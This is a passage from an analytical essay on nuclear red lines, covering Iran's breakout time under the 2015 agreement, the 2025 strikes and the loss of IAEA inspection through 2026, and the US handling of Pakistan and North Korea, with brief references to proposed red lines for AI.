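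There is good evidence that Israel was trying to influence Washington. *Restraining an Ally* describes a deliberate war scare in 2011 and 2012, in which Israel ordered its forces to be ready to strike within 15 days and refused to promise the Americans any warning. It attributes part of the later pressure on Iran's oil exports and central bank to this campaign. Tamir Pardo, who ran Israel's foreign intelligence service, wondered whether Netanyahu was only signalling to the United States. But the threat may also have been real. Barak later said plans for a strike fell through three times between 2010 and 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015).

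Lebovic thinks the argument over where to draw the line distracted everyone from what Iran wanted. People who expected Iran to use a bomb for aggression wanted an early line, and people who doubted that Iran had much use for a bomb were content with a late or vague line. He compares the argument to Cold War disputes over missile numbers, which became less urgent when Americans changed their minds about Soviet aims, although the Soviet arsenal had not changed much. Japan and South Korea have more advanced nuclear industries than Iran, and nobody threatens to bomb them.

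Lebovic convincingly explains why the two sides disagreed. His account is less helpful for deciding when to act, because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot measure intentions, which he calls "opaque and variable". Bush had wanted firmer evidence of a weapons programme before attacking al-Kibar, but his agencies could not supply it.

### How the 2015 agreement produced a year

Negotiations became more serious after Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president in 2013, and an interim deal took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, began diluting or converting its remaining gas enriched to 20%, and accepted daily visits to its enrichment plants. Albright (2014), in *Negotiations On Iran’s Nuclear Program*, told the US Senate that these steps would lengthen the minimum breakout time from 1–1.6 months to about two months. He called the gain "woefully inadequate" for the long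 term and asked for at least six to twelve months, under limits lasting 20 years.

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In the preface, Iran pledges never to "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" (USIP, *The Final Deal*, 2015). The other governments wanted limits that would protect them even if Iran broke that pledge.

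| Subject | Before the talks ended | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% until January 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 enriching, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz only | 15 years |

Iran also agreed to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would make less plutonium, and not to reprocess spent fuel for 15 years.

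The Obama administration estimated that Iran could break out in two to three months before the deal, and the negotiators wanted a year. A rough calculation shows how the limits combined to produce that year. Albright's figures imply that one of Iran's old centrifuges did about 0.9 SWU of work a year. If the waste stays at 0.3% U-235, one significant quantity takes about 740 kg of uranium at 3.67%. The permitted 300 kg was again a weight of gas and contained about 203 kg of uranium, just over a quarter of the amount needed. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium, which would take most of the separative work.

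| Centrifuges | Stock at 3.67% | Work to one significant quantity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 10,000 kg | 1,920 SWU | 41 days |
| 19,000 | 300 kg | 4,420 SWU | 94 days |
| 5,060 | 10,000 kg | 1,920 SWU | 154 days |
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 4,420 SWU | 354 days |

The 41-day figure is shorter than the official estimate partly because it leaves out setup time and assumes every installed machine runs. The comparison between the rows is more informative. Cutting only the stockpile would have given a breakout time of about three months, and cutting only the centrifuges about five months. Cutting both gives almost a year.

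The cap on enrichment level kept the stock limit meaningful, because 300 kg of gas enriched to 20% would have held more than enough uranium for a bomb. Netanyahu's red line had restricted only the stock at one enrichment level, so Iran could still shorten its breakout time by adding centrifuges. The JCPOA limited the number of centrifuges as well as the stock and the enrichment level.

Iran had to scale back its nuclear program before it got relief from the main sanctions. By 16 January 2016 the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, stopped enriching at Fordow and taken the core out of the Arak reactor, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

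Lebovic questions the choice of a one-year breakout time. He argues that the United States would need less than a year to move forces into the region and bomb known plants, while new sanctions would need considerably longer to work. He infers that the US government was unsure of its own willingness to act and of its ability to persuade other countries to join it. He may be right, but it is reasonable to plan for such doubts. Decision time is the hardest term in the warning test to predict, and a government that expects long arguments with its allies should want a breakout time that allows for them.

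### Inspections and objections

A one-year breakout time helps only if someone notices the breakout near its start. The JCPOA therefore extended monitoring beyond the enrichment plants to uranium mines, uranium conversion, and centrifuge production and storage. To run a secret plant, Iran would have needed a hidden source of uranium and centrifuges as well as a hidden building, and a discrepancy anywhere in the supply chain could have exposed it. Lebovic points out that such monitoring need not be perfect, because even a modest chance of detection may deter a government that dislikes risk or values what it gets from the deal.

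Inspectors could also ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran refused, the dispute went to a commission in which the Western members had a voting majority. Any party could take a complaint of cheating to the UN Security Council, where the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council agreed to keep them lifted. This arrangement, known as "snapback", meant neither Russia nor China could protect Iran with a veto.

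The critics' most serious objection was that the limits expired. After 15 years Iran would be free to expand enrichment like any other member of the NPT, and its breakout time would start to fall sharply before then as it brought in better centrifuges. A patient government could comply, collect an estimated $100 billion in frozen assets, and end up closer to a bomb than before. Supporters hoped that 15 years of trade and contact would change Iran's politics, or at least leave time to negotiate a further agreement.

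Critics also feared secret sites. Iran could contest a request for access and keep inspectors out for some weeks while it removed evidence. It had done something similar at Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA suspected tests of high explosives for a weapon. After the agency asked to visit in early 2012, Iran dug up and rebuilt much of the site. At Al-Kibar, inspectors found uranium particles even after Syria had cleared the site, which suggests that a few weeks would not be enough to hide enrichment. The objection is stronger for work on detonators, which can leave no uranium behind.

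Lebovic finds a contradiction in each side's arguments. Critics who warned that Iran would cheat assumed that it was in a hurry and would take large risks for a bomb, while critics who warned that the limits would expire assumed that it could wait 15 years. Many critics made both arguments. Supporters said that strict limits were necessary now but did not explain why it would be safe to relax them later. Lebovic does not show that either fear was unfounded, and a government could reasonably have worried about both because it did not know whether Iran would rush or wait.

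Supporters argued that the agreement would make military action easier if it ever became necessary. Iran would have a smaller programme at fewer sites, and attackers would know more about those sites from monitoring. The argument reassured sceptics in Washington, but it also gave Iran a reason to think that inspectors could help anyone choosing targets.

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The cap on centrifuges had more than seven years left, so the critics' prediction about its expiry was never tested. The agreement included a detailed procedure for punishing Iranian violations, but Iran's main remedy for an American violation was to stop observing its own limits.

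## Iran, 2019 to 2026: near-zero breakout time, the strikes and the loss of inspection

Between 2019 and 2025 Iran cut its breakout time from about a year to a week or less. No single step led another government to bomb its enrichment plants, but Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. As of December 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment, but international inspectors had lost track of enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons. About three months after the strikes, before most of these consequences had occurred, Hendrycks and Khoja offered American action in Iran as the model for deterring AI recursion.

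### From a year to a week

Iran kept to the 2015 limits for a year after President Trump withdrew from the agreement. It began dropping its commitments one by one on 8 May 2019 and stopped honouring them altogether on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In 2021 Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% and then went on to 60%, a level that no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced.

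Brewer and Miller judged in *A Redline for Iran?* (2021) that Iran's breakout time was probably about a month by that December. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as a week. A year later General Milley told Congress it was 10 to 15 days, according to a congressional briefing on the FAS website. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said it was "one or two weeks", KEYT reported. In May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service. The estimates do not fall steadily, probably because officials rounded differently and made different assumptions about setup time.

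The separative-work figures given earlier show which changes mattered most. The table below assumes Iran kept to the 5,060 old centrifuges that the 2015 agreement allowed, and varies only the uranium fed into them.

| Uranium available | Work to one significant quantity | Breakout time | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, the agreed limit | 4,420 SWU | 354 days | |
| As much as needed at 3.67% | 1,920 SWU | 154 days | 200 |
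| As much as needed at 20% | 339 SWU | 27 days | 127 |
| As much as needed at 60% | 62 SWU | 5 days | 22 |

The last two rows assume hasty stripping of the waste, and none of the times include setup. Even so, a stock of 60% uranium would have cut breakout time to about five days with no extra centrifuges. But by June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, including three faster models, in 125 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). At Goldston's rating, four advanced cascades could have finished enriching one bomb's worth of uranium in a week.

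### Why no single step drew a strike

Going to 60% shortened breakout time by fewer days than the earlier enrichment steps. Detection and one meeting of the IAEA's board could already use up the 27 days available from a 20% stock, so a government that had tolerated enrichment to 20% would have gained little warning time by attacking over the move to 60%. That move mattered more for sneak-out, because a hidden plant would need less material and far fewer machines to reach weapons grade.

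The United States had also never decided which Iranian step would trigger an attack. Brewer and Miller noted that every president since George W. Bush had kept "all options" open, but that none had to settle the question while Iran was months or years from having bomb material. President Joe Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon on his watch, and his envoy, Robert Malley, warned it against getting "too close for comfort", but neither named an enrichment level or a quantity of uranium. In practice the American line stayed where Obama had put it, at the weapon itself. US intelligence still judged in September 2024 that Iran was not building a weapon, though its activities had left it better placed to do so (USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances* reproduces the assessment).

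Another reason to wait was the hope of reviving the 2015 agreement. State Department officials said that returning to its limits would lengthen breakout time, but not to a full year as before, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Sealing machines and shipping uranium abroad could not undo that experience, so diplomacy could not recover that part of the lost time.

By mid-May 2025 Iran had also crossed Netanyahu's own red line, and Israel had not bombed an enrichment plant in response. The line he drew on a cartoon bomb in 2012 was at roughly 162 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20%. Iran now held about 274 kg of it, all as gas, and another 409 kg enriched to up to 60%.

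Israel did act on a sign of weapons work. In October 2024 it destroyed a building at Parchin known as Taleghan 2, after indications that Iran had resumed research there on high explosives, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Such research has few innocent explanations, whereas Iran at least claimed a civilian purpose for its enriched uranium.

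### What was known on 13 June 2025

When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, counting only the weight of the uranium in the gas. Inspectors had physically verified all but 8 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It contained up to 265 kg of U-235, or a little over ten significant quantities, which by the IAEA's measure is enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. Goldston's figure of nine assumes a faster process that wastes more uranium. Including uranium enriched to lower levels, Iran had 9,875 kg, nearly fifty times what the 2015 agreement had allowed.

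The agency had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until the bombing. Its inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. The agency said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, as Murphy reported in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026).

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, because for years it had failed to explain traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. The same day, Iran wrote to the agency that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and to install faster centrifuges at Fordow. The IAEA arranged to inspect the new plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning, and inspectors have never seen the plant.

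### Israel's trigger and American intelligence

Israel and the United States justified the attack by arguing that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a nuclear weapon. Like Barak's argument in 2012, this was a claim about capability. On intent, the 2025 US annual threat assessment stated that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not revived the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

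The two governments had much of the same evidence. According to an account CSIS pieced together from leaks and public statements, both had learned by March 2024 of Iranian computer modelling and of experiments with explosives and neutrons that could shorten the path to a crude bomb. In February 2025 they apparently detected a team of scientists exploring a quicker, cruder design. By then, American intelligence had dropped from its public reports the statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. But American analysts still saw no decision by Iran to build a weapon.

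The Americans and Israelis also disagreed about what to measure. The Americans estimated how long Iran would need to build a weapon it could deliver by missile, allowing one to two weeks for the uranium and at least three months for assembly. American intelligence put the total at three to six months, according to a Reuters story retold in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). Mossad's estimate of 15 days was for a crude nuclear device that only had to explode.

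Under the warning test, a government that believes it has three to six months can wait for evidence that the other side has started, but one that believes it has 15 days can't, because inspections and a divided Security Council might use up all of that time. Yet Mossad's figure was an estimate of how fast Iran could go once it decided to, and nothing Israel has made public convinced the IAEA or the American agencies that Iran had decided. Israel had no better proof of intent than Bush had over al-Kibar. It attacked because it thought that waiting for proof would leave too little time to act.

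### Twelve days of strikes

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the campaign ended on 24 June. The IAEA could judge the results only from satellite images. It reached these conclusions about the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

| Plant | Enriching to | Last inspected | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
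| Fordow | 5%, 20% and 60% | 10 June | Very significant damage expected |
| Natanz, main plant | 5% | 27 May | Extensive, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls |
| Natanz, pilot plant | 5% and 60% | 11 June | Upper part destroyed, underground part extensively damaged |

The bombs also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made centrifuge parts, and the Isfahan conversion plant, including the area where Iran could turn uranium into metal. These sites may matter as much as the enrichment halls, because Iran needs the workshops to replace its centrifuges and would need uranium metal for the core of a bomb.

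President Trump called the result "total obliteration". In an assessment that leaked within days, the DIA judged with low confidence that the attacks had set Iran back by only months, that some centrifuges were intact and that the lower levels of Fordow and Isfahan were still usable behind their collapsed entrances. Israeli officials thought the underground halls at Natanz had probably collapsed but were unsure about Fordow. Grossi, the IAEA's head, considered it "extremely unlikely" that any centrifuges at the three sites had survived, because the machines are delicate. Iran International reported in *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) that by September the Institute for Science and International Security had concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

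CSIS attributes part of the disagreement to different sources of intelligence. Israel reportedly had agents on the ground, while the Americans may have relied more on satellite and seismic data. The two also appear to have differed on what Iran would do next. Mossad reportedly called the bombed sites "non-operational" because it expected Iran to abandon them and start again elsewhere. The Americans seem to have assumed that Iran would repair them, which would make the same damage a "setback".

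The DIA was probably wrong about the centrifuges, given what Grossi and the Institute said afterwards. Its estimate of a delay of months has held up better because of the uranium.

### Where the uranium went

On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi took this to mean that Iran had moved the uranium. The morning after the American attack, Vice President JD Vance suggested the same, but by the end of that week Trump and two cabinet secretaries were saying the material had never left the sites. Israeli officials thought it was buried under Isfahan and Fordow.

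Much of the 60% stock was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. According to the leaked DIA assessment, the United States fired only cruise missiles there because its heaviest bunker-busting bomb would probably not have reached the lower levels. The missiles closed the entrances. Dawn reported in *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* that in February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the stock was intact. That month the agency also told Iran it had noticed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. Araghchi said in March that the uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to dig it out, but no outsider has been able to check.

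The delay depends heavily on this. CSIS worked through two cases soon after the strikes:

- If Iran can reach its whole stock, and has the thousands of spare centrifuges it reportedly stored elsewhere, it might need six weeks to install nine advanced cascades and another five to ten days to enrich enough for one weapon. CSIS rounds this to a breakout time of one to three months.
- If the strikes destroyed or buried the 20% and 60% uranium, Iran has to start again from material below 5%. It would need more centrifuges (six months to a year to build), then 10 to 12 weeks to install them and one or two months to enrich. CSIS puts the total at "at least" 6 to 12 months. Done one after another the stages come to between nine and seventeen months, so the lower figure must assume that they overlap.

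Both cases involve guessing how many centrifuges Iran has outside the bombed plants, and the guess may be far off. Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed the IAEA's remaining cameras in June 2022. The agency says it will never be able to reconstruct the record of what Iran made in between. Even one surviving cascade of advanced centrifuges, fed with uranium enriched to 60%, could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in under a month.

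According to Reuters' sources in May 2026, American intelligence estimated before the strikes that Iran would need three to six months for the whole path to a weapon, and after them about nine to twelve months. On those ranges, the strikes added between three and nine months. The post-strike estimate was still the same almost a year later because it measures how long Iran would need once it started, so it doesn't change as long as Iran doesn't start.

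### The inspectors leave

The IAEA suspended its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Chatham House observed in *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) that any negotiation over the programme from then on would have to rely on each government's own intelligence, without agreed facts to start from.

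That agreement, which Grossi and Araghchi signed in Cairo on 9 September, set out procedures for inspectors to return to every declared site. Later that month, the UN sanctions resolutions that the 2015 agreement had lifted came back into force. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded more information about the uranium, and Iran told the agency the same day that it considered the Cairo agreement terminated. Iran had let inspectors into some of the sites that had not been bombed, but it ended those visits too, except at the Russian-supported power station at Bushehr.

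Iran argues that it can't run normal inspections at sites that other countries are threatening to bomb again. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that doing so was "legally untenable and materially impracticable." The IAEA replies that a government cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also suggested that requests for access might be a way of finding out how well American weapons had worked. This suggestion is self-serving but not absurd, because an honest inspection report on Fordow would show the world, including anyone planning a second attack, which halls had survived the first.

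Inspectors had already lost some access before the attacks, because Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to them more than four years earlier. They were still weighing the uranium itself, but the strikes ended that. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). By December 2026, they had not done so for nearly eighteen months.

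The loss of inspection also offsets some of the time the strikes gained. Before the strikes, Iran's breakout time was less than a week, but inspectors were inside two of the three plants in the last few days before the bombing and would have had a fair chance of noticing a change. Now breakout probably takes months, but the warning has to come from satellites and spies. If they missed the first six weeks of work at a hidden site, and Iran could get to its stock of 60% enriched uranium, other governments might have only days left to respond, about as many as they had in early June 2025. American officials have long said they could detect a dash for a bomb, but they said so when inspectors were also watching the declared plants.

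### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time as part of a much wider war.

The attacks did little damage to the enrichment programme. They hit the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and struck a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The enrichment plants were already wrecked, and the uranium was too deep for the strikes to reach. This probably explains why the American estimate of nine to twelve months did not change. By May the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ground raid on the Isfahan tunnels to remove the uranium, which suggests it did not expect air strikes to solve the problem.

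The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the same in April. The two governments were at war and had opposite reasons to mislead, so their agreement is some evidence that the claim is true.

Washington's terms seem to have changed during the war. According to Netanyahu, Vance told him in April that the United States aimed to remove all enriched material from Iran and stop enrichment there for years, perhaps decades. In October, the war's eighth month, Vance told Reuters that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity. Murphy pointed out that nobody knew exactly what Vance meant. If he meant it literally, the United States had moved from demanding no enrichment to demanding less of it, which is roughly what the 2015 agreement had provided.

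### September to December 2026

On 1 September 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's stock of enriched uranium, or confirm that enrichment had stopped. The still widely quoted figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate for one day in June 2025 (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In a joint statement, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran had given the agency no access to any of its declared nuclear sites, and no information about them, during the reporting period (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

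The board then referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. It was the board's first such step against Iran in 20 years, according to *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours maximum pressure on Iran. Even FDD did not expect much from the referral, because Russia and China had voted against it and could veto any new penalty. Grossi went to the Council in late October to ask for immediate access, Al-Monitor reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

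In November the agency turned its attention to the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it had missed by a day. It was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know its exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, where Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium. If so, Iran might have the uranium and a place to enrich it under one mountain, but the plant might equally be an empty hall. In its letter of June 2025, Iran said only that it intended to establish a plant, and it has since told the agency that the attacks hit the plant. One visit would settle much of this, and in February the IAEA even offered to begin by looking at the design documents in Tehran.

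Gharibabadi said on 16 November that Iran would keep inspectors out of the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Three days later the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and Grossi told the board that his inspectors had visited only Bushehr that quarter, Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country, that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, and that Iranian experts would be able to rebuild the damaged installations, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Press TV is a state outlet, so the claim about rebuilding deserves some caution.

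### Did force work?

In the FDD brief, Andrea Stricker argues that the strikes "prevented" Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons and destroyed much of its capacity to enrich uranium and build a bomb. The second claim is well supported, since Iran lost three working plants, some 20,000 centrifuges and several of the workshops that made them. Eighteen months later it had no known bomb. A government that thought Iran was two weeks from a crude device could reasonably call that a success, even if it had to repeat the strikes every year or two.

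"Prevented" is harder to defend because it assumes that Iran would otherwise have built a weapon, and American intelligence did not think Iran had decided to. The claim that bombing Osirak delayed Iraq by ten years has the same weakness. Stricker also concedes in her brief that more than 9,000 kg of enriched uranium may have survived at the bombed sites, though she doubts that Iran has recovered it.

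Others argue that the strikes gave Iran a better reason to want a bomb. It had stayed in the NPT and let inspectors into its declared plants, and two nuclear-armed states bombed them. Within days Araghchi said the treaty had "failed" to protect the programme, and Iranian officials hinted that they might reconsider membership, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 25, 2025* (2025). By the following spring Iran was explicitly threatening to leave in response to the attacks on its territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* page. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, refused to give up the 60% uranium and said Iran might enrich to 90% for nuclear propulsion.

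So far this is mostly talk. Larijani was not announcing a decision, Iran was still bound by its safeguards agreement that autumn, and no verified evidence shows that it has used the absence of inspectors to move towards a weapon. Iran may also be threatening to leave the treaty because the threat is one of the few things it has left to bargain with. But Iraq's secret programme after Osirak went undetected for years, and finding nothing in Iran during eighteen months without inspectors is weak evidence that it has not moved towards a weapon.

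The two views are compatible, since one concerns what Iran can do and the other what it wants. Analysts can at least estimate, in months, how far the strikes set back Iran's capability. Nobody has a comparable estimate for its motives, and the best evidence on them is out of date. American intelligence based its 2025 judgement that Iran was not building a bomb partly on the fact that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme, and he is no longer supreme leader.

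## Limits that were not enforced: China, Pakistan and North Korea

The United States tried to keep China, Pakistan and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but all three now have them. It considered attacking China and North Korea, and it warned Pakistan that its aid was at risk. The cases of Iraq, Syria and Iran are famous because Israel and the United States bombed nuclear plants there, and someone who knew only those cases might wrongly conclude that any state that goes too far gets attacked.

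Adding these cases only partly corrects the picture, because people remember them for their outcomes too, and threats that work are easier to miss. Few people outside the field know that American pressure helped end weapons research in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. Nobody can therefore calculate from the well-known cases how often a red line holds. The unenforced ones are more useful for learning why governments back away from their own limits.

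### Four weaknesses in a red line

One explanation is that the lines were badly drawn. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Daniel Altman describes a crisis as a contest in which one state tries to take something without asking and the other draws lines to prevent it. The first state looks for a gain that stays just short of the line, or so close to it that its opponent would rather accept the result than fight. Altman argues that four weaknesses in a line make this easier, and he and Nicholas Miller later applied them to nuclear programmes.

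- An arbitrary line sits on a smooth scale with no natural break near it. A state can go slightly past it, then slightly further, and no single step seems worth a war. A ban on nuclear tests has the opposite quality, because there is no such thing as a slight nuclear test.
- An imprecise line leaves it unclear which acts would cross it. A ban on a "nuclear weapons capability" has this problem.
- An unverifiable line is one that a state can cross without outsiders being able to detect or prove it.
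- An incomplete line closes one route to the goal and leaves another open, as Netanyahu's 2012 limit did by ignoring centrifuges.

Critics have found some of the same faults in the proposed lines for AI, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls unclear and impossible to monitor.

Altman's main statistical evidence is that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. That fits the theory, though states may seize land in such places simply because those are the places they dispute. A state may also cross a weak line for reasons unrelated to the line's weakness. Pakistan is a good case for separating the effect of a line's weakness from other reasons for crossing it, because the United States gave Pakistan a numerical limit.

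### Pakistan and the 5% limit

In April 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its uranium enrichment programme, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the channel for American help to the Afghan rebels. Washington obtained an exemption from its own law so that aid could resume.

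In December 1982, President Ronald Reagan told Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, which steps would endanger the aid: assembling or testing a nuclear device, passing on the technology for one, violating international safeguards, or reprocessing spent fuel outside them. The list was incomplete in Altman's sense because it mentioned reprocessing, which yields plutonium, but not uranium enrichment, which was Pakistan's main effort.

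In 1984, after Zia told the US ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich above 5%, American officials argued over how to turn this remark into a red line, as the historian William Burr describes in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015). The Pentagon wanted to warn Zia only that breaking the limit would have the "gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to tell him that aid would end. Adelman feared that vaguer wording would lead Zia to expect American money even while he stockpiled bomb material.

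Reagan's letter of 12 September 1984 was closer to the Pentagon's version. He wrote that enrichment above 5% would have "the same significance" as unsafeguarded reprocessing, and the same implications for the security relationship. Reagan did not state the penalty, though Zia could infer it from their conversation in 1982.

The 5% limit was precise and had a natural justification, since power reactors run on fuel enriched to up to about 5%. But it didn't cap Pakistan's centrifuges or its stock of enriched uranium. By the arithmetic given earlier, enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so Pakistan could have kept its promise and still done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

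Pakistan did not use this loophole. In his reply that November, Zia denied any intention of making a nuclear device, left out the 5% figure and admitted to "some misgivings about the value of unilateral gestures" while India refused mutual inspections. White House staff found the letter disappointing, and officials discussed holding back a shipment of Sidewinder missiles, but in March 1985 the administration told Congress that it would supply 500 of the missiles.

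Pakistan received another mild signal from a court case in Texas. Customs agents in Houston had arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani, for trying to smuggle out krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. Under a plea bargain, he was only deported. Arch Turrentine, an official at Adelman's agency, thought the affair had wrongly suggested to Pakistan that Washington was "rather relaxed" about its weapons programme.

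Adelman told the White House in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986) that by June 1986 Pakistan had broken the pledge and made enough highly enriched uranium for at least one device. Intelligence reports that year put its enrichment at 93.5%. Adelman wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" when American officials confronted him with the evidence in April, and that more words without action would only strengthen Zia's belief that he could lie "with impunity".

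Adelman inferred from Zia's behaviour that Zia thought the Americans were bluffing. Pakistani records would be better evidence, but the inference is reasonable because Zia had been getting away with breaking his assurances for years. Secretary of State George Shultz had told Reagan as early as December 1982 that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking them, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

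Zia could also retaliate. The CIA judged in September 1985 that if Washington cut off aid, he would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and work harder on the bomb. Ending aid was the penalty for crossing the line, but even Adelman, the official who argued hardest for enforcing the line, assumed that the United States would not want to end aid because of Afghanistan. He proposed only a pause in military sales during a review lasting until the end of September, in the hope that Zia would "blink". Adelman admitted that if Zia did not, the United States might have to reverse itself and lose credibility.

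Later events support the view that the war in Afghanistan protected Pakistan. From 1985 the law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The certifications continued through 1989, when some officials believed that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February of that year. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush did not certify, and aid stopped. The timing is not conclusive, because Pakistan's programme had also advanced by then. But the US government knew where the line was and that Pakistan had crossed it, so its greater concern for the war explains six years of tolerance better than vagueness or ignorance does.

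Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that the United States tried to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, contrary to the common claim that it did little. When that failed, they argue, it fell back to opposing further steps such as testing. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, after India had done so. A test was much harder to hide than the earlier steps, but Pakistan may also have given up little by waiting. By 1985, experts at the US Department of Energy reportedly thought that Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its design without a nuclear test.

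### North Korea and the fuel rods

The United States came much closer to using force against North Korea. In 1994 the North ejected international inspectors from its reactor at Yongbyon and prepared to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. William Perry and Ashton Carter, who were senior Pentagon officials at the time, later wrote that this would have produced enough plutonium for about six bombs within a few months, according to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*.

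Washington was watching for the movement of fuel rods from the reactor to the reprocessing plant. This was a good place for a red line because both buildings were visible by satellite and it would be hard to dispute whether the rods had moved.

Perry, the defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the Yongbyon site with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, and believed this would not spread radiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017). In this respect the Americans were in a better position than Israel, which had attacked Osirak early because it thought it could not bomb a working reactor. Planners examined each building and worked out where a precision weapon would have to land. One of them told PBS they were "absolutely confident" of a surgical strike that would set the programme back by years.

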